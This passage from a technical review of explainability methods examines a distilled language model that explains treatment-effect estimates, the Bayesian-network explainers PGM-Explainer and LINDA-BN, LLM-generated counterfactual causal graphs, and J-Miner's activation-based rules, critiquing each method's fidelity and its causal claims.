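On data for 1,834 young people, 98.8% of the descriptions passed the automatic check. That check compares the text with the small model's own sum, so it can't detect a sum that misrepresents the black box. For the boy above, the small model's numbers added up, but its estimate was 0.329 instead of 0.215. The interaction was its strongest reason for a larger benefit, at +0.073, although in the black box the interaction lowers the benefit by 0.016. The small model also left out his mathematics score and added his sex.

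The small model and the black box had the same most important feature in 81% of cases, but their estimates had a correlation of only 0.71. The small model recommended the course to everyone, including all 34 people for whom the black box advised against it, so its 98.1% agreement with the black box on recommendations is no better than that of a rule that always recommends the course.

When Pan and colleagues trained the small model directly on the true effects in simulations, it did well, with correlations above 0.9. They conclude that distillation itself loses almost nothing and that most errors come from the black box. That conclusion needs qualifying, because the correlation on real data was 0.71. Some of the variation lost there may be noise, since the small model was closer to the truth than the black box in the simulations. Losing noise would improve the small model's estimates, but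 it would also make the model less accurate as an explanation of the black box.

### Does it count as interpretable?

A counsellor can follow the small model's explanations without training in statistics, which is an advantage over a chart of feature contributions. But the usual requirement, which Ghose and Ravindran also adopt, is that the model itself be small enough to understand, and a language model with about two billion active parameters is too large to meet it. Its explanation is another output, and no experiment in the paper tests whether changing a feature changes the estimate as the explanation implies. The correct arithmetic is little evidence that the explanation is accurate, because the residual can make any set of terms add up.

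The small model is therefore better described as a second black box that produces explanations. The pipeline's readable surrogate is the set of feature contributions and the interaction from step 1. Together these account for 74% of the variance in the black box's estimates, whereas the small model's correlation of 0.71 corresponds to about 50%, though the two figures may not cover the same people. A program on the same laptop could use a template to turn those contributions into sentences and avoid the errors that the small model adds.

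## Bayesian networks that explain a graph neural network

A sum of contributions describes a black box well when each input affects the output mostly on its own. Graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected things such as atoms in a molecule or accounts that rate one another, are harder to describe this way. As Hua, Luan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Graph Neural Networks Intersect Probabilistic Graphical Models*, these networks pass messages between neighbouring nodes in every layer, like the network that learned particle forces. A prediction can therefore depend on several nodes in combination.

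*PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) approximates a graph neural network's predictions with a small Bayesian network, which can represent combinations of inputs that a linear surrogate like LIME's would miss. "PGM" stands for probabilistic graphical model, the broader class that includes Bayesian networks.

### A network of three variables

A Bayesian network consists of arrows between variables, with no cycles, and a probability table for each variable. Suppose a black box predicts that an account with two neighbours, A and B, is trustworthy. An analyst repeatedly hides the features of some accounts at random and notes whether the prediction changes. In the Bayesian network, arrows run from A and B to the variable T ("the prediction changes").

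The tables for A and B have one entry each, because the analyst hides each account with probability 0.5. The table for T has four (all the numbers are invented):

| A | B | Probability that the prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.1 |
| hidden | visible | 0.7 |
| visible | hidden | 0.7 |
| hidden | hidden | 0.9 |

The probability of any full set of values is the product of one entry from each table, *P*(A) × *P*(B) × *P*(T | A, B). Together, the tables can answer questions that none of them answers alone. For example, if the prediction has changed, how likely is it that A was hidden? Each row of the table occurs a quarter of the time, so

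$$P(\text{A hidden}\mid\text{change})=\frac{0.25\times(0.7+0.9)}{0.25\times(0.1+0.7+0.7+0.9)}=\frac{0.40}{0.60}\approx 0.67$$

The probability that A was hidden also depends on B. If the prediction has changed and B was visible, the probability is 0.7/0.8, or 0.88. If B was hidden, it is 0.9/1.6, or 0.56, because B already accounts for the change. A and B are independent at the start but become dependent once the analyst looks at T.

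The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that makes it independent of all the rest. In a Bayesian network, it normally consists of the variable's parents, its children, and its children's other parents. A's blanket is therefore T and B. Someone who knows the values in a prediction's Markov blanket can ignore every other variable, so the blanket is a natural choice for a short explanation.

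### From perturbed graphs to a Bayesian network

PGM-Explainer explains one prediction at a time, in five steps:

1. Perturb the graph by replacing the features of randomly chosen nodes with the average over all nodes.
2. Query the black box with the perturbed graph. For each node, record whether the program perturbed it and whether the black box's prediction for it changed.
3. Repeat this 400 to 4,000 times, depending on the data set.
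4. Keep the nodes whose records are statistically dependent on the target's record.
5. Search for the Bayesian network that best fits the records of these nodes.

A black box with three layers can pass information only three steps along the graph, so the program ignores nodes further than that from the target. If the prediction concerns the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic, the program records for each node only whether it perturbed that node, and uses a separate variable to record whether the prediction changed.

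The method needs no gradients. It is also efficient for producing many explanations, because one query returns predictions for every node in the graph and the same records can be reused to explain different targets.

### Which nodes to keep

Two theorems support step 4. Let *S*(*v*) be the set of nodes whose records are dependent on that of node *v*, including *v* itself. The first theorem states that the Markov blanket of a target *t* lies within

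$$U(t)=\bigcup_{v\in S(t)}S(v)$$

The program collects everything dependent on the target and then everything dependent on those nodes. The second round is needed to find the other parents of the target's children. In the example, testing A against B alone would find no dependence, but T is dependent on A, and B is dependent on T.

The second theorem covers targets that have no children in the Bayesian network. The blanket then consists only of parents, all of which depend directly on the target, so *S*(*t*) is enough.

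The first version tests every pair of nodes, so the number of tests grows with the square of the number of candidates. The second tests each candidate only against the target. With 100 candidates, the first runs roughly 5,000 tests and the second runs 100. Both versions avoid conditional tests, which require much more computation. Testing whether two nodes are dependent given the values of ten yes-or-no variables would require a separate test for each of 1,024 combinations.

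Both theorems assume that the data have a "perfect map", a Bayesian network that implies exactly the independences in the data. Vu and Thai acknowledge that some data have none. Suppose the program perturbs A and B half the time each, and the prediction changes whenever it perturbs exactly one of them. As with the greedy tree-building algorithm, neither A nor B shows any effect alone, so the program discards both.

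The algorithm also weakens the first theorem's guarantee because, after collecting *U*(*t*), it keeps only the few nodes that depend most strongly on the target. The other parents of the target's children may not depend on the target at all, so the nodes that the second round adds are likely to be dropped first.

### The BIC score

The search in step 5 compares networks by the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

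$$\text{BIC}(\mathcal{B})=\log P(\mathcal{D}\mid\hat\theta,\mathcal{B})-\frac{\log n}{2}\,\text{Dim}(\mathcal{B})$$

Here 𝒟 is the set of *n* records, ℬ is a candidate network, and θ̂ is the set of probabilities that make the records most likely under that network. Dim(ℬ) is the number of free probabilities in the network's tables. The first term measures fit and never falls when the search adds an arrow, because a larger table can always reproduce a smaller one. Without the second term, the highest-scoring network would connect nearly all the variables.

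In the example, an arrow from A to T adds one free probability to a network without arrows. With 800 records, the penalty for that is (log 800)/2, or 3.3 points, and the fit improves by 69 points, so the arrow stays. If hiding A raised the chance of a change only from 47% to 53%, the fit would improve by 1.4 points and the search would omit the arrow. With 4,000 records, the same effect would improve the fit by 7.2 points against a penalty of 4.1, and the search would include the arrow. A missing arrow may therefore mean only that the sample was small.

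The penalty grows quickly with the number of parents. When the black box classifies nodes, each record has four possible values, so a node with two parents needs 48 free probabilities and one with three needs 192. With 800 records, a third parent must improve the fit by more than 480 points.

With unlimited data, the BIC gives its highest score to the perfect map, if one exists, or to a network that implies the same independences. Finding the best network is hard because ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ networks. Vu and Thai use hill climbing, which makes small changes to the arrows as long as the score improves. It can stop at a network that no small change improves, even if another network scores higher.

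### Reading the result

The paper's main example uses a random graph of 300 nodes with 80 five-node shapes attached. The black box predicts each node's role within its shape, and the task is to explain why it gives node E the role coloured purple. With no information about the nodes around E, the Bayesian network gives purple a probability of 47.2%. Given the state of one neighbour, A, the probability rises to 65.8%.

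These percentages describe E's role across the perturbed graphs, not the black box's confidence in its original prediction. They would normally be higher if the program perturbed fewer nodes.

Users can also require that no arrow leave the target, so that its whole Markov blanket appears as parents. In an example for another node, C, this kept the same five nodes but reversed one arrow and added two, for a total of seven arrows. The number of free probabilities rose from 87 to 267. C's table then has a row for each of 64 combinations of its parents' values. A sample of 800 provides an average of about 12 records per row, so many of the table's entries will be rough estimates. Vu and Thai find the larger network more intuitive because the reader doesn't have to work out which nodes belong to the blanket.

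### Benchmark and human-subject results

Vu and Thai tested the method on six artificial data sets of this kind. They scored each explanation by the proportion of its listed nodes that belonged to the same shape as the target. They compared the method with SHAP, which gives each input a share of the prediction, and GNNExplainer, which looks for a small part of the graph that carries most of the information about the prediction. GNNExplainer's published scores were higher than those Vu and Thai got from its public code, so the table gives both.

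| Shapes and base graph | SHAP | GNNExplainer, published | GNNExplainer, rerun | PGM-Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, random graph | 94.7% | 92.5% | 72.9% | 96.5% |
| Houses, informative features | 74.1% | 83.6% | 75.0% | 92.6% |
| Grids, random graph | 87.2% | – | 74.1% | 88.5% |
| Cycles, tree | 88.4% | 94.8% | 86.2% | 95.4% |
| Grids, tree | 64.1% | 87.5% | 84.2% | 87.8% |
| Bottles, random graph | 74.1% | – | 61.2% | 95.3% |

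PGM-Explainer scored highest on every data set, but it beat GNNExplainer's published scores by less than a point on the two tree data sets. Its largest lead was on the bottle data set, which the researchers designed so that no single neighbour reveals a node's role.

Five of the six data sets in the experiment have constant features, apparently the same for every node. Replacing such features with their average changes nothing, so the researchers must have perturbed them in some other way that the paper doesn't describe.

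The next test used two networks of Bitcoin traders who rate one another. An account in an explanation counted as wrong if it had not rated the target or had rated it negatively. With three accounts per explanation, PGM-Explainer's precision was 87.3% on one network and 83.3% on the other. SHAP scored 53.7% and 60.7%, and GNNExplainer 37.5% and 38.5%. But a negative rating may be why the black box classifies an account as untrustworthy. The measure makes sense only for accounts classified as trustworthy, and the paper doesn't say whether the test was limited to those.

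In the human-subject test, the black box classified handwritten digits from graphs whose nodes were small patches of the image. Ten people scored explanations for 48 correctly classified digits on a scale of 0 to 10, based on how important the highlighted patches seemed. PGM-Explainer highlighted 3.08 patches on average, while SHAP and a simple gradient method each highlighted three. Vu and Thai report that people scored PGM-Explainer much higher, but they show the scores only in a plot. The test measures whether an explanation looks sensible to people, but a black box may rely on patches that look irrelevant to them.

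An independent test gave more mixed results. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, trained graph neural networks on 50,000 molecules, using tasks such as detecting boron, where it is known which atoms should matter. When no atom mattered more than the others, PGM-Explainer correctly singled out none in 98% of cases, the best result of any method, compared with 39% to 79% for gradient methods. When certain atoms did matter, PGM-Explainer ranked them above the rest with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.81 to 0.87 for the gradient methods. A method that gave every atom the same score would do perfectly on the first test, so a tendency to score atoms evenly probably explains part of both PGM-Explainer results.

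*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) compared twelve explanation methods on eight kinds of graph neural network. SubgraphX, which searches for connected pieces of the graph, was the best method on average for explaining predictions about whole graphs.

All these tests reduce PGM-Explainer's output to a list or ranking of nodes. They don't evaluate its arrows or probabilities, which are the reason to use a Bayesian network. Vu and Thai also report no running times.

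### LINDA-BN and its four rules

*An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (Moreira, Chou and colleagues, 2020) presents LINDA-BN, a method that fits a Bayesian network around a single prediction from tabular data, such as a patient's record. LINDA-BN scales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and draws 300 new inputs by moving each feature up or down by at most 0.1. It gets the black box's prediction for each input, sorts each feature's values into four bins, and finds a network by hill climbing. It shows the whole network if there are at most ten variables, and otherwise only the Markov blanket of the predicted class.

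The user then judges the prediction by four rules:

- **High confidence:** Arrows run from features to the class, and the black box's class has a probability near 1.
- **Unreliable:** The class is independent of every feature.
- **Contrast:** The most probable class in the network is not the one the black box predicted.
- **Uncertainty:** The two agree, but the class has a probability well below 1.

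Moreira and colleagues tested the rules on two neural networks, one for diabetes that was 73.8% accurate and one for breast cancer that was 98.4% accurate. The table shows how the rules classified the diabetes test cases.

| Black box's prediction | High confidence | Contrast | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 76% | 18% | 6% |
| True negative | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| False positive | 57% | 14% | 29% |
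| False negative | 86% | 0% | 14% |

The "unreliable" pattern never occurred. The table only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that contrast and uncertainty usually indicate mistakes. These two patterns were more common for false positives than for correct predictions, yet most mistakes fell under "high confidence". Among people whose diabetes the black box missed, 86% fell under "high confidence", a larger share than among those whose diabetes it correctly identified. On the breast cancer test data, every false positive was classed as high confidence.

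This is unsurprising because the rules measure how stable a prediction is under small changes, and a black box can be wrong throughout a region. The result also depends on the size of the changes. With very small changes, 92% of the diabetes cases counted as high confidence. When the changes could cover half of a feature's range, almost 80% counted as uncertain.

The rules also make little use of the Bayesian network. An analyst could get nearly the same warnings by counting how many of the 300 predictions match the original. In one breast cancer example, arrows run from six features to a class whose probability is essentially 1. If the prediction never changed in the sample, the data can't show that any feature influences it, and those arrows must come from how the search program works.

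Moreira and colleagues report no fidelity score, running time or user study. Like Vu and Thai, they don't measure how well the Bayesian network predicts the black box's output for new perturbations. Burger evaluates local surrogates on inputs not used to fit them, and the same check here would take only a few hundred more queries to the black box.

### What the arrows mean

Vu and Thai write that a network with a high BIC score reveals "the reasons behind the model's decision". The main objection is that the network's arrows describe dependences in the sampled data, which need not be causal.

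The direction of an arrow can be arbitrary. In a network with only A and T from the three-variable example, an arrow from A to T gives the probability that A is hidden and the prediction changes as *P*(A) × *P*(T | A) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With the arrow reversed, it is *P*(T) × *P*(A | T) = 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4. The two networks fit any data equally well and have equally large tables, so they get the same BIC score. But the reversed arrow can't be causal, because the prediction can't cause the analyst to hide A. Moreira and colleagues also warn readers about this, because some of their networks have arrows from the class to the features.

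Under the stricter definition in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020), a feature helps to explain a prediction if some intervention on the feature would change the distribution of the prediction. An association between the two isn't enough, because a third factor may influence both. Suppose a network that detects pneumonia in X-rays responds to the type of scanner, and hospitals use portable scanners for the sickest patients, who often have fluid around the lungs. The prediction will then be associated with fluid even if the network doesn't use the fluid to make it.

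The method learns a graph from labelled images. A two-headed arrow in the graph represents a hidden common cause. The method rules out arrows from the prediction to the features, and it marks an arrow as ambiguous where the data can't distinguish a cause from a hidden common cause. This is more cautious than an ordinary Bayesian network, but it still assumes that every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow rather than two effects that happen to cancel out.

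An analyst who can query the black box can do better by intervening on the input. PGM-Explainer perturbs nodes at random, so nothing else can influence both the choice to hide A and the change in the prediction. In the example, the effect of hiding A is

$$P(\text{change}\mid do(\text{hide A}))-P(\text{change}\mid do(\text{show A}))=0.8-0.4=0.4$$

where "do" means that the analyst sets the value instead of merely observing it. This is a real causal effect of the input on the output. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) also estimates effects of this kind by probing a model with chosen inputs, without access to its parameters.

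PGM-Explainer partly loses this advantage when the black box classifies nodes, because each record combines a node's perturbation with the change in that node's own prediction. Suppose perturbing node W changes the predictions for both V and the target, while V's features have no effect on the target. The records of V and the target will still be dependent, and V may appear in the explanation. The search could find that W accounts for the dependence, but only if W is among the nodes the program kept.

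Even in a clean intervention, the measured effect of 0.4 for hiding A depends on how often the analyst hides B. The effect would be 0.6 if B were always visible and 0.2 if B were always hidden. It also depends on what replaces the hidden features. If an atom's features are replaced with the average over all atoms, the result matches no element, and the black box's output may change because the input is unusual.

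Proszewska and colleagues used a more natural change to check which atoms their black box used, replacing the relevant atoms with carbon and keeping the original labels. The black box's F1 score fell from 99.8% to 0 for boron, but only from 94.0% to 39.6% for a group of more complicated patterns. Its boron predictions clearly depend on the boron atom, while its predictions for the complicated patterns must sometimes depend on something that remains after the change.

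No experiment on inputs can reveal how the black box computes its answer. One network might find the larger of two numbers by comparing them, and another might calculate (*a* + *b* + |*a* − *b*|)/2, but both give the same output for every input. To study causes inside a network, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats its activations as the variables of a causal model and considers, for example, what the network would output if one activation were set to a particular value. That experiment requires access to the activations, which neither PGM-Explainer nor LINDA-BN has.

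## A causal graph of how a language model classifies text

PGM-Explainer hides nodes and LINDA-BN shifts numbers, but a passage of text has no fixed list of features to hide or shift. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, have the language model under study name the features and write the changed texts itself. They then build a graph in which the text influences a few concepts, such as fever, and the concepts influence the model's answer. The method has four phases and needs only prompts and answers:

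1. Classify the texts with the model and replace the true labels with its answers.
2. Have the model propose concepts that separate the classes, and have it code every text on every concept.
3. Have it rewrite each text repeatedly, changing one concept at a time.
4. Learn a graph from the codes and the model's answers.

The researchers studied three models from 2025 (Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-OSS-20b) on three tasks: deciding from a patient's description whether the illness is migraine, sinusitis or influenza, judging whether a film review is positive, and choosing the better of two answers to a question from Reddit. For *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write the 1,448 patient descriptions from a known causal graph, in which the disease determines the symptoms.

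### Naming and coding the concepts

In phase 2 the model reads batches of nine or ten texts, balanced between the classes, and proposes concepts that help to tell the classes apart. It then codes each concept in each text by the classes it supports. A concept can support any subset of the classes, so three diseases give 2³ = 8 codes:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The symptom is absent |
| 1 | It fits migraine only |
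| 2 | It fits sinusitis only |
| 3 | It fits influenza only |
| 4 | It fits migraine and sinusitis |
| 5 | It fits migraine and influenza |
| 6 | It fits sinusitis and influenza |
| 7 | It is present but fits all three equally |

With two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, there are four codes.

A filter keeps a symptom only if its code is between 1 and 6 in more than a third of the texts. If fever is absent from 500 of 1,000 texts, fits all three diseases in 100, and fits one or two diseases in the other 400, the filter keeps it. But the filter drops a symptom that appears in 10% of texts, even if it settles the diagnosis every time. With two classes the threshold rises to half, which may be why the concepts for film reviews are so general. For gpt-OSS-20b they were recommendation, enjoyment, tone, audience engagement and overall quality, and some of these are almost the same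 as the label.

Each final list has at most five concepts. For the diseases, Gemini's list was fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity, and the other two models had the same four plus fatigue. These lists recover only some of the variables in the LIBERTy graph, although Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues write that they recover the variables. The graph has at least eight concepts, and two of them, headache and dizziness, are in none of the lists.

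### One step with the headache text

Each original text starts a chain of 11 steps. In each step, the program draws a random class for each concept in turn and asks the model for a rewrite. If the concept already supports that class, the rewrite should remove the link. Otherwise, it should create one.

In the paper's example, the original text is "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light", the concept is sensitivity to light, and the class is migraine. The model has coded the concept as evidence for migraine, so it is instructed to weaken that link. It writes "I feel a strong headache since this morning" and then codes the new text.

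The program accepts a rewrite if it passes two rules:

- **Target:** The concept's new code must include the chosen class if the aim was to create a link, and exclude it if the aim was to remove one.
- **Side effects:** The codes of at most one or two other concepts may change, depending on the setting.

Suppose a rewrite changes the codes for light sensitivity, headache and fever from 1, 4 and 0 to 0, 7 and 0 (invented numbers). The first rule holds because the new code for light sensitivity, 0, excludes migraine. The headache now fits all three diseases, but the limit allows one such side effect. The new text is therefore added to the data and becomes the starting point for the next rewrite. If a rewrite fails, the model is told what went wrong and gets up to five more tries.

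The prompt makes side effects more likely. Its worked example strengthens the link between headache and migraine by adding a throbbing headache that worsens with light, which also introduces light sensitivity.

### Why this is not Metropolis–Hastings sampling

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues call phase 3 "MCMC-inspired" and compare its rules to a Metropolis–Hastings test. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples by moving from state to state, with each move depending only on the current state. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which *Score-based Metropolis-Hastings for Fractional Langevin Algorithms* (2026) traces to papers from 1953 and 1970, chooses the moves so that the samples follow a target distribution π. From state *x* it proposes a state *x*′ with probability *q*(*x*′|*x*). In the notation of this example, the acceptance probability in *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning*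 (2024) is

$$\alpha(x,x')=\min\left(1,\frac{\pi(x')\,q(x\mid x')}{\pi(x)\,q(x'\mid x)}\right)$$

If the algorithm rejects the proposal, it stays where it is and counts the current state again.

Suppose there are only two texts, A and B, and the target gives A three times the weight of B. The algorithm always proposes the other text, and it accepts every move from B to A but only a third of the moves from A to B. In the long run it spends three quarters of its time at A, because moves in the two directions are then equally frequent (3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 × 1). Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the analyst doesn't need to know their total.

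The two rules in phase 3 contain neither π nor *q*, and a rejected rewrite adds nothing to the data. Nobody has specified a target distribution for the texts. If every rewrite added or removed exactly the requested class and changed nothing else, each concept would take each of its eight codes equally often in the long run. Fever would then be absent from only one text in eight, however rare it is among real patients.

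Actual rewrites don't achieve even that artificial target, because some changes are easier to write than others. Suppose, for simplicity, that a symptom can only be "present" or "absent", and that the model succeeds in 90% of attempts to add it and 45% of attempts to remove it. The chain will then hold a text with the symptom two thirds of the time.

Other researchers have used a language model to write the proposals and kept the probability ratio. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) runs the full algorithm on a model's texts, and its target is the model's probability distribution raised to a power. In *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026), a language model proposes hypotheses in words, and the program decides whether to accept each one by comparing how well it and the old hypothesis predict a batch of data. This rule leaves out *q*, so it is also only an approximation, but it has a stated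 target.

A missing target can matter because the graph search in phase 4 tests which codes are independent of one another, and the results can depend on how often each combination of codes occurs, not only on how varied the texts are. The side-effects rule also removes some evidence of dependence. If the model can't remove fever without changing the codes for fatigue, congestion and facial pressure, the program rejects the rewrite, so that strong dependence doesn't appear in the data.

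### The cost for ten concepts

With ten concepts, each original text goes through 11 × 10 = 110 attempted changes. An attempt needs one rewrite and one coding if it succeeds at once, and six of each if it uses all five regenerations. Every accepted text also needs a label. The total per original text is therefore between

110 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 330 and 110 × (6 + 6 + 1) = 1,430 queries.

For 1,000 texts, that is 330,000 to 1.43 million queries, or fewer if each prompt holds several texts. The expansion would produce at most 110,000 new texts, but ten concepts with eight codes each allow more than a billion combinations. Using five concepts halves the number of queries and reduces the number of combinations to 32,768, so the limit of five is sensible.

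Concept extraction and expansion cost about $540 for Gemini. For the two models that ran on the researchers' own computers, the equivalent cost was under $5. Learning the graph takes minutes on an ordinary processor. The paper does not report the number of queries or the running time of the expansion.

### How well the graphs predict the answers

Phase 4 uses the σ-CG algorithm, which allows cycles, unlike a Bayesian network search. The researchers require every arrow between a concept and the model's answer to point to the answer. To measure fidelity, they use logistic regression to predict the answer from its parents, which are the concepts with arrows pointing to it. They learn the graph and the regression from 80% of the expanded data and test them on the rest, repeating this ten times. They compare these predictions with predictions from every set of concepts that lacks at least one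 parent.

| Task | Model | Accuracy, parents | Accuracy, average of other sets | Parents among the best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Gemini-2-Flash | 67% | 61% | 100% |
| Diseases | gpt-OSS-20b | 67% | 59% | 100% |
| Diseases | Qwen3-14B | 63% | 56% | 50% |
| Reviews | Gemini-2-Flash | 80% | 77% | 80% |
| Reviews | gpt-OSS-20b | 84% | 78% | 100% |
| Reviews | Qwen3-14B | 80% | 75% | 80% |
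| Choosing answers | Gemini-2-Flash | 79% | 74% | 57.5% |
| Choosing answers | gpt-OSS-20b | 83% | 78% | 53% |
| Choosing answers | Qwen3-14B | 64% | 62% | 64.4% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the language model's own answer, which is usually called fidelity. It is low for the diseases, given that random guessing would give 33% and that the codes should make the task easy, since each one already indicates which diseases the symptom supports. One possible explanation is that the rewritten texts are harder than real ones, because the procedure keeps removing and adding important clues.

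The parents beat the average of the other sets in all nine cases, but this is a weak test because the other sets include single concepts and exclude every set that contains all the parents plus something else. If all five concepts are parents, every other set contains less information. A comparison with the full set of concepts would show whether the graph leaves out anything useful.

The appendix also says that other sets sometimes tied with the parents but never outperformed them. This claim is hard to reconcile with Qwen's result for the diseases, where the parents missed the top three in half of the runs.

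The researchers also predicted each concept's code from its own parents. Accuracy was 53% to 65% for the diseases, 60% to 61% for the reviews and 77% to 88% for choosing answers, again higher than the average of the other sets. In a separate experiment, adding the rewritten texts to the training data generally improved prediction. But the researchers had expanded the test data in the same way, which favours training data of the same kind.

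### Convergence and stability

The standard checks for MCMC start several chains from widely different points and test whether they settle into the same distribution. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues run only one chain per text, so they consider these checks unsuitable. They instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much each new batch of texts changes the overall distribution of code combinations. This divergence shrinks anyway as the data grow, so they compare it with two reference curves. The upper curve shows the divergence if every new text had a combination not seen before, and the lower one shows it if every new text repeated an old combination. For all three models and all three tasks, the measured curve started near the upper one and moved towards the lower one.

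In the plots for the diseases and the reviews, however, one "iteration" is the full expansion of one more original text. The curves therefore show that further originals contribute few new combinations. They don't show convergence in the MCMC sense, which means that a chain's distribution no longer depends on its starting point. The printed formula for the lower curve is also wrong, because it gives −0.35 when a new batch is as large as all the earlier data, and this divergence can't be negative.

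For stability, the researchers learned ten graphs at each stage of the expansion, each from a random 80% of the data, and kept the arrows that appeared in at least five. They then counted the arrows that differed between stages. According to the main text, this count drops to zero. According to the appendix, it does so for Gemini and Qwen, but for gpt-OSS-20b it levels off at a small number above zero. The researchers ran this check only on the diseases and the reviews.

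Successive stages share most of their data, so some agreement is inevitable. A stronger check would repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of concepts, but the researchers ran concept extraction only once because of the cost. They acknowledge that different batches could have produced different concepts. They also conclude from the differences between the models' lists that the models reason differently about film reviews. The single extraction weakens that conclusion, because two runs of the same model might also have produced different lists.

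### One model in every role

The model under study names the concepts, codes them, writes the new texts and judges whether they pass. Using the same model for all four tasks makes sense because the aim is to describe how this particular model interprets the texts. But the model may describe its own decisions wrongly, and the method has no independent check for such errors.

The graph can miss a factor that affects the model's answers if the model never names it. When the models chose between two answers, swapping the order changed their choice in more than 30% of cases. The researchers used both orders, which removed this bias from the data, but the published concepts for this task, such as clarity and practicality, don't include position. A reader of the graph would therefore not learn about one of the strongest known influences on the decision.

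The codes may also depend on the answer. The model has access to the whole text when it codes a fever as evidence for influenza, so the code may reflect a diagnosis it has already made. The arrow should then run from the diagnosis to the code, but the search can't find this because the researchers ruled out arrows that start at the answer.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the model's self-assessment may spread through the procedure. They argue that the two acceptance rules reduce this risk, and they leave human audits, outside validation and agreement between several models to future work. This is only partly convincing, because the same model supplies the codes that the rules check. The rules can catch a clumsy rewrite, but not an error in interpretation that the model repeats each time.

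Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues could have checked their disease results against LIBERTy's own data, which records the true symptoms behind each text and includes matching texts in which one symptom differs, but they kept only the raw descriptions. Toker and colleagues used those matching texts to test seven methods of explaining five models. On the diseases, rewriting texts with a language model did worst, scoring 0.36 for ranking the effects of symptoms correctly, where 1 is perfect. A method that looks for similar existing texts scored 0.75. The test covered the effects of single concepts, not graphs, but it used the same kind of text.

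In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to change the details of a person or house to flip the model's own prediction. On income data, 97% of the changes worked, but they were usually much larger than necessary. When the models were asked for the smallest possible change, only 36% worked. These models are weaker than current ones, and phase 3 would discard many bad rewrites because it checks each one with a new query.

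Another of their findings is more directly relevant to phase 2. In 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model never explicitly tried to predict its own answer, and it often referred to the decision boundary of an external model. The prompt for naming concepts has a similar weakness because it asks which symptoms distinguish the diseases, and the model can answer that from medical knowledge without any insight into how it classifies text.

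### J-Miner and the classifier's internal states

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reads a language model's hidden states instead of asking the model about itself. Its black boxes are language models that the researchers fine-tuned for a single task, such as detecting spam. At each word of the input and each of several layers, J-Miner converts the activations into scores for every token in the model's vocabulary and records the top three. A token such as "click" becomes a variable that is 1 if it appears anywhere among the recorded tokens and 0 otherwise. J-Miner excludes label words such as "spam".

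It ranks the variables by how differently they behave in the two predicted classes:

$$\Delta(v)=|\pi_1(v)-\pi_0(v)|$$

Here π₁ and π₀ are the shares of inputs in each predicted class for which variable *v* is 1. If "click" is active for 90% of the messages that the classifier labels as spam and 10% of the others, Δ is 0.8. With both classes weighted equally, the best rule using only "click" then has a fidelity of ½ + 0.8/2 = 90%. J-Miner keeps the top 16 variables and fits either a weighted sum or a logical rule with at most five conditions.

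The next table gives fidelity on new texts for classifiers built from Qwen3.5-0.8B. The last column is the fidelity of a weighted sum of 16 words that appear in the text.

| Task | 1 variable | Logical rule | 16 variables | 16 literal words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.8% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Formality | 83.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Film reviews | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
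| Toxicity | 77.8% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Sarcasm | 58.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| Mean | 76.7% | 86.0% | 88.8% | 71.7% |

The figure for film reviews is higher than the 80% to 84% for the causal graphs, but the models differ, and Gao and colleagues tested on real reviews instead of rewritten ones. J-Miner's fidelity is much lower on texts that the classifier gets wrong. On 281 such texts, the 16-variable rules reproduced only 66.2% of the classifier's decisions.

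The words in these short rules can mislead, because only 9.8% of activations occur when the word itself is in the text. In "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable "amazing" is active at "soooo" and counts towards a positive classification, although "bad" and "worse" outweigh it. To test whether the variables matter, Gao and colleagues deleted the words where the most influential variable was active. The classifier's score moved in the predicted direction 51% to 74% of the time, on average 12 percentage points more often than after random deletions.

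J-Miner needs the classifier's weights and hidden states, so an outside auditor can't use it on a model available only through an API. Its default version translates the activations using averaged gradients between layers, so it isn't a non-gradient method. A simpler translation without gradients was slightly more faithful on four tasks (90.8% compared with 89.9%), but only 24 of its 64 variables were complete English words, compared with 63 for the default version. For each of these six tasks, building a rule takes one pass over 1,194 to 2,400 texts, but the paper gives no running times.

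Once the rule exists, it can run without the classifier. Gao and colleagues trained a text model with 33 million parameters to predict the 16 variables from the text alone, and the rule's fidelity rose to 91.1%. When they also trained that model on the classifier's decisions, fidelity reached 93.3%, but the predicted variables matched the classifier's less closely, with about four of the 16 wrong on average. The second version is therefore a less reliable guide to the internal evidence behind the classifier's decisions.

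## A language model that writes surrogates of stroke prediction models

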